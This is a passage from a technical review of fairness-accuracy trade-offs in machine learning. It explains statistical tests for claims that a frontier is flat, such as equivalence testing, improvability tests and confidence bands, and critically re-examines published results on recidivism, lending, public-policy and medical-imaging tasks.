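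self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict class 0 and class 1. If all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. If they split 83 to 18, it is 0.70. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and any one model's decision is close to a coin toss. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

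Cooper and colleagues then compared error rates between groups after averaging over the models. They also combined the models by majority vote, with the option to abstain for people whose self-consistency was below 0.75. On most benchmarks, the groups' error rates were close to equal without a fairness method, though Adult was one of two exceptions. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap in average false positive rates was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across splits. For random forests on 244,107 mortgage applications from New York, the gap in average false negative rates between Hispanic and other applicants was 0.7 points.

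A frontier can look flat because of chance variation between training runs. Suppose a researcher trains one unconstrained model and measures a gap of 10 points, when the average over many retrainings would be 2. The researcher then applies a fairness method, which involves retraining, and the gap falls to 3 points with no loss of accuracy. The plot shows a flat frontier, but retraining the original model would probably have produced a similar drop. The researcher can rule this out by retraining the unconstrained model as many times as the constrained one and plotting the averages along with their spread. If the unconstrained average is already near parity, the benchmark can't show how much accuracy is lost in closing a large gap.

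Cooper and colleagues also see their results as evidence against an inherent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because a trade-off would be hard to see on a task with almost no gap to close. They also measured gaps in error rates, so their results don't show whether equal selection rates would lower accuracy.

The gaps themselves also have problems. Averaging each group's error rate over many models lets opposite errors cancel, and, as they acknowledge, the resulting gap may not be that of any single model. The voting method produces a usable model, but its error rates leave out everyone it declines to judge. That would be almost half of the defendants in COMPAS when the simpler version of the method is used with random forests.

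The figures for Adult also fit poorly with the usual definition of a false negative rate, the share of truly positive people whom the model misses. The random forests' overall error was 17%, and their reported false negative rates were 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. Only about 24% of people in Adult are positive (high earners), so misses at those rates would account for less than 3 of the 17 points. The false positive rate would then have to be about 19%, which is very high for this dataset. The reported rates look more like shares of everyone in each group. About 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so on that reading the models missed about 38% of high-earning men and 49% of high-earning women. The gap would be about 11 points rather than 6.3, and it would disadvantage women instead of men.

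Chance matters far less in Cruz and Hardt's census datasets because they are large. The gaps between white and Black people were near zero on two of their tasks, which supports Cooper and colleagues, but the gaps on the income task were too large for a few unlucky training runs to explain.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) distinguishes this problem of experimental measurement from the conceptual problem that Cooper and Abrams raised about labels. The two problems need different remedies. Retraining and larger test sets reduce the noise in a frontier, but they do not correct the error that biased labels introduce.

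## Testing whether a trade-off is present

A trade-off may exist even when the most accurate model on a frontier and one near parity do not differ significantly in accuracy, though readers often conclude otherwise. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no loss in accuracy and checks whether the data contradict it. The smaller the test set, the less likely the test is to detect a real loss. Suppose a lender tests two models on 500 applicants. In 17 cases only the unconstrained model is right, and in 13 only the fairer one is, so the fairer model is 0.8 percentage points less accurate. The difference is far from significant, but the 90% interval for the loss runs from −1.0 to 2.6 points, so the data do not rule out a loss of 2 points.

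### Ruling out a loss

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the negligibility margin unless the data contradict this. Both models make predictions for the same n cases. Let b be the number that only the unconstrained model gets right and c the number that only the fairer model gets right. The other cases cancel out in the difference in accuracy.

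loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on 600 of 10,000 cases, split 310 to 290. The accuracy loss is 20/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.245 points. The 90% interval is 0.2 ± 1.645 × 0.245, or about −0.2 to 0.6 points. The lender can rule out a loss above 1 point but not a loss above 0.5.

A 90% interval gives a test at the 5% level because only its upper end matters here, and the true loss lies above that end in about 5% of samples. Statisticians call this one-sided test a non-inferiority test. A full equivalence test would also check that the fairer model isn't better by more than the margin.

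These are the possible results with a margin of 0.5 points:

| 90% interval for the loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 points | the loss is negligible |
| 0.16 to 0.24 points | the loss is real but negligible |
| −0.2 to 0.6 points | undecided |
| 0.7 to 1.5 points | there is a trade-off |

The second row shows the interval the lender would get from a million cases with the same proportions. An ordinary significance test would indicate a trade-off there, although the loss is less than half the margin.

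The lender needs to keep each model's prediction for each case, because the two accuracy figures alone give a much wider interval. If both models are about 80% accurate and the lender treats their errors as independent, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.1 points and no longer rules out a loss of 1 point.

The lender also has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise it could look at an upper limit of 0.6, choose a margin of 0.7 and declare the frontier flat. The margin should reflect how serious a wrong decision is and how much accuracy the model adds, which was only one point for the employer's model.

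### Testing whether a model can be improved

A small loss of accuracy matters only if the gap really shrinks, so a claim of "no trade-off" needs evidence on both. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, test the two together. They start from an algorithm already in use and ask whether some permitted alternative meets three conditions:

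- accuracy in group A > (1 + Δ_A) × current accuracy in A
- accuracy in group B > (1 + Δ_B) × current accuracy in B
- fairness gap < (1 − Δ_F) × current gap

The null hypothesis is that no alternative meets all three conditions. If every Δ is 0, the test is for any improvement, however small. A negative Δ_A or Δ_B works like a negligibility margin. For example, with a current accuracy of 80% and a Δ of −0.01, the alternative's accuracy has to exceed 79.2%.

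1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to find a promising alternative, by any search method.
3. Use the other half to test each condition, with bootstrap samples to measure the uncertainty. The alternative has to pass all three tests, so its p-value is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half the significance level, which is 0.025 for a test at the 5% level.

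Repeated splitting makes the test harder to manipulate. An analyst who secretly reran a single-split test ten times and reported the best result could have as high as a 40% chance of a false finding. Auerbach and colleagues prove that using the median p-value is safer, given enough splits. At the 5% level, seven splits are enough if the p-values are independent.

They applied the test to the US health care algorithm, described earlier, that treated health costs as a measure of health needs. The data cover 48,784 patients, of whom 5,582 are Black. The hospital automatically enrolled patients with risk scores in the top 3% in a care programme. Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy in each group by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' averages. Their alternative was a random forest that predicted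 illnesses without using race and also enrolled about 3%. These are averages over their seven splits:

| | Hospital's algorithm | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. Varying the Δs showed that an alternative could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy in either group. The largest accuracy gain the test could establish with no increase in disparity was 9%.

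Much of this improvement probably comes from predicting illnesses instead of costs. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the enrolled patients' health costs and kept the same fairness measure, they found no significant improvement. Whether the hospital had a less discriminatory alternative therefore depends on whether its legitimate aim was to find the sickest patients or the most expensive ones.

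Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show that the frontier is flat. Suppose the current model has an accuracy of 75% and a gap of 20 points, while the best achievable accuracy is 80% at that gap and 76% at parity. Moving from the current model to parity can then raise accuracy by one point, even though the frontier drops by four points. To test for flatness, a developer should start from the most accurate model available and set the accuracy Δs to match the negligibility margin.

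Failing to reject is also ambiguous, as Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge. It could mean that no better alternative exists, that the dataset is too small, or that the search missed a good candidate. Their proof that the test eventually detects a real improvement does not cover candidates with fairness gaps close to 0, where the bootstrap becomes unreliable, but in simulations the test had reasonable power with perfectly fair candidates.

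### Comparing a model with every possible rule

A different kind of test avoids the search by estimating the limits of what any rule could achieve. Plot group A's error rate against group B's, as Liang and colleagues do. The set of points that some rule can reach is convex, because it includes every random mix of two rules. The boundary of a convex set is easier to estimate than that of an arbitrary shape, since it's enough to know how far the set extends in each direction. For any weights w_A and w_B, the analyst estimates

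lowest attainable score = smallest possible value of w_A × error in A + w_B × error in B

For each pair of weights, the analyst predicts the expected weighted error of approving and of rejecting each person, takes the smaller of the two, and averages these values over everyone. This doesn't require training a fair model for each pair.

Suppose a model has an error of 20% in group A and 30% in group B. A less discriminatory alternative would have errors no higher than these and a smaller difference between them, so its average error, with equal weights, would be below 25%. If the lowest attainable average is 25%, no such alternative exists and the model is on the frontier. If it is 23%, an alternative may or may not exist, and the analyst tries other weights. The model is on the frontier if its weighted sum of errors is the lowest attainable for at least one choice of weights. Some choices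 put a negative weight on the lower of the two errors, because a model on this frontier may have higher errors in both groups than another model but a smaller difference between them. If the model's weighted sum is above the minimum for every choice, by more than sampling error can explain, there is a less discriminatory alternative.

Researchers can use the same estimates to test whether banning group membership as an input makes the frontier worse, and to measure how far a model is from the fairest point on it.

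In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this approach, which two of them developed earlier. The original version measured accuracy and fairness with the same kind of error. The new version also allows different measures, such as overall errors for accuracy and the demographic parity gap for fairness. It handles unobserved outcomes too, a problem that affects most lending data.

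A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Suppose a new rule would approve 50 of 1,000 applicants whom the lender rejected. These approvals would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points if all 50 would have repaid, and lower it by 5 if all would have defaulted. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

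When accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness is demographic parity, Liu and colleagues check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the lender's model on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

The other solution assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features repay at the same rate. The lender can then reweight the outcomes it has. If it approved a quarter of the applicants with certain features, each approved applicant in that group counts four times. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on information that isn't in the records. The method also needs some approvals among every kind of applicant, which a lender with a strict cut-off doesn't have. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application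 to real data.

Auerbach and colleagues point out that the frontier method compares a model with all possible rules, including ones the decision maker couldn't use. As far as they know, the method can't handle a fixed number of places or a requirement that an applicant's score never fall as income rises, both of which their own test can handle.

### Intervals around the curve

Taufiq and colleagues estimate a band for the frontier of a particular class of models, such as neural networks of a given design.

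1. Train the single network described earlier, which takes the fairness weight λ as an input. Draw λ at random during training, so that the network learns to minimize prediction loss + λ × penalty for every λ. Each λ gives one classifier.
2. Hold out some data (10% in their main experiments). For each λ, use it to calculate a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy and an upper limit on its gap, each with 97.5% confidence.
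3. Combine the limits. If accuracy is at least 78% and the gap at most 9 points, then with 95% confidence the smallest gap achievable at 78% accuracy is no more than 9 points. This holds however badly the network is trained, because the classifier itself is an example.
4. Estimate the other side of the band. A classifier with a gap of at least 4 points doesn't prove that a better one couldn't reach 2. Taufiq and colleagues therefore train a few more networks in the ordinary way, usually two, and check whether any of them beats the curve. If one does, they lower the limit by the largest shortfall they find.

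With the gap on the horizontal axis, models to the right of the band are probably suboptimal, since another network could match their accuracy with a smaller gap. Points to the left of the band are unlikely to be achievable. In the COMPAS example, one model gave different curves on two test splits. Both curves are inside the band, so sampling error is enough to explain the difference. A third curve, from a badly trained network, is to the right of the band.

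The band also separated good methods from poor ones across four datasets of tables, images and text. About 45% of the points from adversarial training were suboptimal, compared with 21% for the Reduction method and 2% for networks trained separately at each fairness strength. No method had more than 3% of its points on the unlikely side of the band.

The suboptimal side is more reliable. Step 4 changed the lower limit for only two of the 12 curves in the main experiments, but two extra networks of the same design can't reveal a weakness they all share.

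A developer can test for flatness by reading the band at one negligibility margin below the best accuracy. Suppose the best accuracy is 84% and the margin is 1 point, so the developer reads the band at 83%. If the smallest achievable gap there is between 0 and 2 points, the developer can get close to parity with a negligible loss of accuracy. If it is between 6 and 12 points, there is a trade-off, as long as the lower limit is right. A range of 0 to 12 points is inconclusive.

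The width of the band depends on the statistical method as well as the data. With 1,000 held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval for accuracy of ±4.3 points. The usual normal approximation gives ±2.5 points at an accuracy of 80%, but only the Hoeffding interval is guaranteed to be valid for small samples. The 95% level applies to one point on the curve at a time, so a developer who searches the curve for a favourable point needs a wider band.

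### How each group's sample size matters

Fallah and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds along the whole frontier at once, so a planner can choose a point after seeing it. They study a single linear regression that has to serve two groups, and measure each group's error by the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. The planner picks weights for the two errors and fits the model to n_A people from group A and n_B from group B. At the worst point on the frontier, the distance between the errors the planner intended and those of the fitted model shrinks roughly in proportion to

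1/√n_A + 1/√n_B

The smaller group accounts for most of this sum. With 10,000 people from group A and 100 from group B, it equals 0.11. Doubling group A's sample lowers it only to 0.107, but doubling group B's lowers it to 0.081. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the population, so it's more useful for planning data collection than for drawing intervals.

Estimation error also affects the groups unequally. Suppose the only feature has a variance of 1, and each extra unit raises the outcome by 1 in group A and by 3 in group B. With the groups weighted equally, the best shared coefficient is 2, which adds 1 to the squared error in both groups. If the developer estimates the coefficient as 2.1, the added error is 1.21 in group A and 0.81 in group B. The average rises by only 0.01, so a developer who monitors only overall accuracy would miss the new gap of 0.40 between the groups.

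Estimation can raise one group's error more than another's even when the samples are the same size. This happened in simulations with 30 people per group, where group B's features varied more and its error rose by more than group A's. When the features varied equally, the two groups' errors rose by similar amounts, even with 50 people from one group and 30 from the other.

The best way to divide a sampling budget depends on what the planner already knows. A lender with many application forms but few repayment records may know how applicants' characteristics vary within each group. If so, it should collect more repayment records from the group with the larger weight, the noisier outcomes or the more varied characteristics. If the groups differ only in weight, and group A's weight is 0.8, group A should get 80% of the sample.

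If the lender has to learn about the features from the same sample, an additional error arises that grows with the difference between the groups' coefficients. Equal samples reduce this error most. In the simulations, as the groups became more different, the best split moved from close to the planner's weights towards half and half. The exact results apply to linear regression, but Fallah and colleagues find the same effects, to a first approximation, in logistic regression.

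### What to report

Anyone who claims that a frontier is flat should report the negligibility margin, intervals on both axes, the number of people behind each group's rate, and the smallest loss the data could have detected. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detection, that loss is

smallest detectable loss = 2.49 × standard error

For the lender's 10,000 cases, it is 2.49 × 0.245, or 0.6 points. This is also the smallest margin that the equivalence test had an 80% chance of confirming if the true loss was 0. To have the same chance of confirming a margin of 0.5 points, the lender would have needed about 15,000 cases, assuming the models still differed in correctness on 6% of them.

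The table shows a report for those 10,000 cases, with invented recall figures. The gaps are signed differences (group A minus group B) because estimates of absolute gaps are too large near parity.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Negligibility margin, set before testing | 1 point |
| Loss of accuracy (90% interval) | 0.2 points (−0.2 to 0.6) |
| Smallest detectable loss | 0.6 points |
| Truly positive people in the test set | 1,500 in A, 500 in B |
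| Recall before | 80% in A, 68% in B |
| Gap before (95% interval) | 12 points (7.4 to 16.6) |
| Recall after | 77% in A, 76% in B |
| Gap after (95% interval) | 1 point (−3.3 to 5.3) |

The lender can say that it reduced the gap from about 12 points to no more than about 5 with a negligible loss of accuracy, but not that it reached parity. Narrowing the last interval to ±2 points would take more than four times as many positives in each group. Group B accounts for about three quarters of the variance in that estimate, so more positives from group B would narrow the interval fastest.

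## Applying the checks to published flat frontiers

Some of the best evidence for flat frontiers comes from programmes that can help only a fixed number of people. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) closed large gaps between groups on four such tasks with almost no loss of precision. Three of the tasks came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations.

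| Task | Cases | Places | Base rate | Groups compared | Test periods | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people likely to return to jail (Kansas) | 61,192 | 500 | 12% | white and non-white people | 10 | 0.84 |
| Inspecting apartment buildings for serious violations (San Jose) | 4,593 | 500 | 43% | richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 9 | 0.47 |
| Supporting students likely to drop out (El Salvador) | 801,242 | 10,000 | 25% | students old for their grade and others | 5 | 0.71 |
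| Helping classroom projects likely to miss their funding goal (US) | 210,310 | 1,000 | 24% | poorer and richer schools | 10 | 0.83 |

The last column reports a test of whether closing the gap changed precision. The fairness measure is the ratio of the groups' recalls, so parity is 1 instead of 0.

1. Train many models on past data.
2. Score the next group of cases in time. Recall can only rise as a group gets more places, so one division of the places gives every group the same recall. Find that division.
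3. Retrain the models, give each group the same number of places in a later period, and measure precision and recall there.
4. Move forward in time and repeat.

Before the adjustment, the disparities ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in the jail task to 250% in the school task. The first experiment adjusted every model for one test period of the jail task. Precision fell by 0.0006 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0087 across models. On a list of 500 people, that is an average of 0.3 fewer correct selections, with a standard deviation of about four. In the full tests, precision never differed by more than one percentage point.

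### Measures and labels

Precision among a fixed number of places is a demanding measure. Each true positive that drops off the list adds two wrong decisions, because the programme misses someone who needs help and gives the place to someone who doesn't.

change in accuracy = 2 × places × change in precision / all cases

El Salvador's task covers about 300,000 students a year. If precision fell by ten points, the programme would reach 1,000 fewer future dropouts, but accuracy would fall by only 0.67 points. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that when a model selects few people, accuracy can fall only slightly, while precision can still change sharply.

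The labels are less uniform. A student's failure to return to school and a project's failure to raise its money are recorded outcomes. The Kansas programme is meant to prevent jail bookings, but bookings also depend on policing. If police book Black residents more often for the same behaviour, equal recall among people with bookings doesn't mean that the programme reaches equal shares of those who need treatment. In San Jose, a violation usually appears in the records only after an inspector visits the building, and the city can't inspect all of its properties every year. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) also warn about biased labels in their follow-up on the same four tasks, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*.

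### Methods and the expected shape

The follow-up also tested a wider set of methods.

| Method | Effect on the recall disparity | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the protected attribute | smaller in two tasks, unchanged in one, slightly larger in one | moderate loss in the school task |
| Constraint on false negative rates during training | slightly smaller in three tasks, clearly larger in one | varied |
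| Choosing a fairer model from those already trained | parity in crowdfunding, a ratio of 1.27 in the jail task, no improvement in housing | loss of nearly half in crowdfunding |
| Group-specific thresholds | removed entirely in most cases | negligible loss in all four tasks |

Group-specific thresholds make the crowdfunding frontier nearly flat, but a team that only chose among trained models would have drawn a steep one. This agrees with Cruz and Hardt's results on census data. The training constraint was at a disadvantage because it equalizes rates at the model's own cut-off, which then shifts to fit the fixed number of places. Resampling the training data also gave inconsistent results. Only agencies that are allowed to use race, income or age to divide the places can use the thresholds.

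The flat shape is plausible for short lists. As with the D²/4 rule for the lender, the first changes affect people whose chances are almost equal. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups will return to jail, and a list of 500 includes 180 of them from group A and 120 from group B. Precision is 60%, and recall is 50% higher in group A. Moving 67 places from A to B roughly equalizes recall in both of these cases:

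| People near the cut-off | Average chance of return, people removed | Average chance of return, people added | True positives per group | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 46.5% | 43.5% | 149 | 59.6% |
| Few | 55% | 35% | 143 | 57.3% |

Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesise that their tasks resemble the first row, because short lists have a high cut-off with many true positives on both sides. They expect larger programmes to face steeper trade-offs.

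Goethals and colleagues found a less regular pattern. They equalized recall on six benchmark datasets while varying the share of people selected from 1% to 100%. The average loss of precision was between 0 and 1.4 points. But on four of the datasets, the loss was largest when few people were selected, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They agree that the loss can be negligible when very few people are selected, but only if the base rate is much higher than the share selected and the model predicts well enough. The school task meets the first condition, since the programme selects about 3% of students and 25% drop out.

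Requiring equal recall causes a very large loss when a model can identify the positives in one group but not in the other. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this loss can grow without limit. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each contain 500 true positives, and a programme has 100 places. The model finds 100 people in group A who are each 80% likely to be positive, but gives everyone in group B the same 5% chance.

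| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Expected true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal recall | 6 | 94 | 9 |
| Equal share of the achievable true positives | 50 | 50 | 42.5 |

The last rule, their proposed alternative, compares the true positives found in each group with the number the programme would find by giving that group all 100 places (80 in A, 5 in B). With two groups, the rule always keeps at least half of the highest possible total number of true positives. Rodolfa and colleagues also name unequal predictability as a likely source of steeper trade-offs, so an agency that wants to rely on their result should first compare precision near the cut-off in each group.

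### Sample size and the negligibility margin

One percentage point of precision is 5 people in the jail task, and 5 buildings, 10 projects and 100 students in the other three. The models were roughly twice as precise as random selection in those three tasks and more than four times as precise in the jail task. Losing one point would remove about 4% or less of each model's gain in precision over random selection, so one point is a defensible margin.

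The published tests are ordinary t-tests, not equivalence tests, so they don't establish that the true loss is below that margin. If the measured loss were 0.5 points with a p-value of 0.84, the standard error would be about 2.5 points and the 90% interval would run from roughly −4 to 5 points. The observed differences are small, but a p-value of 0.84 doesn't make them more certain than one of 0.47 would.

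Much of the noise may come from changes between periods that affect both lists. Comparing the lists within each period would remove that noise. If the lists differ in 67 of their 500 places, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points in one period and 0.4 over ten independent periods. The latter is small enough to rule out a one-point loss if the true loss is close to 0. But the periods probably aren't independent. Lamba and colleagues space them four months apart for the jail task and two months apart for housing, while both outcomes cover a full year, so neighbouring periods share many events.

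The size of the original gap is also uncertain. The school task has only five test periods, one of which started with a low disparity. In the follow-up, the unadjusted disparities on the four tasks ranged from 30% to 100%, well below the earlier maximum of 250%.

Rodolfa and colleagues chose how many places on the list each group got using one period and measured the results in a later one, so the flat result doesn't come from fitting thresholds to the test set. In the jail task, the flat result also held for other list sizes. Recall was 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people before the adjustment, and the two were nearly equal afterwards. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more. Other researchers can rerun the crowdfunding task with public data and code, but the data for the other three tasks are confidential.

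Together, these checks suggest that the frontier for the four programmes really is nearly flat. The one-point limit is an estimate and still needs an equivalence test.

### Similar accuracy on 102 datasets

A flat result can also come from averaging over many datasets. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) propose BADR, a method that gives each group's average training error its own weight. It uses bilevel optimization, with an inner step that trains the model for the current weights and an outer step that adjusts the weights to improve a chosen fairness measure.

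The experiments compared BADR with four other ways of setting the weights for men and women. The 102 datasets cover two census tasks, predicting employment and commuting time, in the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. Every model was a logistic regression.

| Weighting | Mean accuracy | Mean unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.28% | 0.295 |
| Uniform | 76.37% | 0.343 |
| Balanced by group size | 76.34% | 0.347 |
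| Minimax (lowest error for the worst-off group) | 76.33% | 0.337 |
| One group only | 75.85% | 0.318 |

BADR was 0.09 points less accurate than uniform weighting and reduced unfairness by 14%. Tanji and colleagues call this better fairness without loss of accuracy, because the differences in accuracy are minor compared with the standard deviations of about 12 points.

Those standard deviations describe how much the datasets differ from each other. If every model were 88% accurate on one task and 64% on the other, the mean would be 76% and the standard deviation 12 points, even if every state gave identical results. A method could then lose accuracy on every dataset and the loss could still be far smaller than the standard deviation. By the same standard, the improvement in fairness would also count as minor, since it is less than half the standard deviation of unfairness, which is about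 0.10.

The useful figure is the difference between two methods on the same dataset. If these differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 90% interval for the average loss would be 0.01 to 0.17 points, a real but negligible loss. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the interval would be −0.7 to 0.9 points, too wide to show whether the loss is below a margin of 0.5 points. Even these intervals treat the datasets as independent, although the datasets come from only two prediction tasks in one country.

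A more basic problem with the regression results is that they average prediction errors across college grades, Parkinson's scores, crime rates and school marks, so the dataset with the largest numerical scale dominates the mean.

The classification frontier is also short, since its fairest point still has 86% of the unfairness of uniform weighting. Under the lender's D²/4 rule, closing the first 14% of a gap causes about 2% of the total loss, so a loss of 0.09 points here would grow to about 4.5 points at parity. The rule is for a different fairness measure and a different kind of model, so 4.5 points isn't a forecast, but it shows that accuracy could fall much further beyond a short flat stretch.

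Training more models with different group weightings wouldn't necessarily lengthen the frontier. With two groups and a fixed training procedure, every weighting produces a model on a single path from one trained only on men to one trained only on women. Group-specific thresholds and direct fairness penalties could reach points outside that path.

The fairness measure also needs checking. It compares predictions for pairs of individuals instead of rates for groups. In the 2017 definition by Richard Berk and colleagues, which the paper cites, it depends on the squared difference between the two individuals' scores. If the experiments use raw scores this way, shrinking every score by a tenth would reduce measured unfairness by 19% without changing any yes-or-no decision. Reporting the gap in selection rates or recall for the same models would show whether anyone's treatment had changed.

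### When fairness methods don't beat ordinary training

The medical imaging results in *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) are not a flat frontier, though they can look like one. *MEDFAIR* compared ordinary training with ten methods meant to reduce bias or make models more robust, using over 7,000 models trained on ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. The main measure was AUC, which scores how well a model ranks patients. It was calculated for all patients and for the worst-off group, as was the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups.

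No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three. This was also true when they trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, such as chest X-rays from a different source. SWAD, a method that averages many versions of a model from the same training run, ranked first on overall and worst-group AUC, but its lead over ordinary training wasn't significant.

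The significance test used each method's average rank, so it ignored the size of the differences in performance. The ten datasets give 20 combinations of dataset and patient attribute (age, sex, race or skin type). With 11 methods and 20 combinations, two average ranks have to differ by about 3.4 places to be significant at the 5% level. A method could be slightly better on almost every combination and still not reach that difference.

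Some of the datasets are also tiny, the smallest having only 110 brain scans. Suppose a fifth of those scans formed the test set, divided about equally by sex and diagnosis. If the AUC was 0.8 for both sexes, the standard error of the AUC gap between them would be about 20 points. Zong and colleagues averaged three training runs per experiment, but that doesn't remove the error from a small test set.

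None of the methods reliably closed the gap, so their results can't show how parity would affect accuracy. The same is true of the seven clustered methods on the health insurance task. In the four policy tasks, the adjusted models were close to parity, so their precision could be compared with that of the original models. The medical result is evidence about the methods, and the best achievable frontier could still be either flat or steep.

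Group-specific thresholds couldn't have closed this gap either. They change who gets a positive decision but not how the model ranks patients within a group, so each group's AUC stays the same. Zong and colleagues note that methods such as SWAD sometimes improved predictions for every group while widening the gap between groups.

The choice among ordinarily trained models made a clearer difference. Selecting settings by the worst-off group's AUC instead of overall AUC significantly improved that group's results, with no significant loss overall. If a comparison selects settings this way for the fairness method but not for ordinary training, readers could mistake an improvement from selection for an effect of the method. Cooper and colleagues found on other benchmarks that retraining alone can also change a gap.

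*FairMedFM* (2024) has since extended this kind of benchmark to 17 medical imaging datasets and 20 foundation models, which are large models trained for many uses. The extra datasets would give a rank test more power.

### The three cases compared

The first column gives each explanation for a flat plot and what it predicts. The other columns give the evidence from each case.

| Explanation and prediction | Rodolfa and colleagues | Tanji and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
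|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no trade-off: models near parity perform nearly as well on new data | Supported: near parity in later periods, with precision within 1 point | Untested near parity: 86% of the unfairness remains | Untested: no method reliably closes the gap |
| Weak measure: real harm barely moves one of the axes | Unlikely: each lost true positive lowers precision | Possible: smaller scores may reduce unfairness without changing decisions | Possible: the AUC gap can widen when every group benefits |
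| Biased labels: better labels would change the slope or the gap | Possible for jail bookings and housing violations | Less likely: the labels are survey answers about work and commuting | Possible: three datasets have known label noise |
| Narrow set of methods: a new method would change the frontier | Unlikely: thresholds did better than the alternatives tested | Likely: five weightings of one kind of model | Possible: the comparison covers only training methods |
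| Sampling error: the data could hide a real loss | Possible: 5 to 10 periods, probably overlapping, and no equivalence test | Undecided without differences for each dataset | Likely on the smallest datasets |
| **Verdict** | Probably a real, nearly flat frontier for these short lists | Nearly flat over a short stretch, with no evidence about parity | A cluster away from parity, not a flat frontier |
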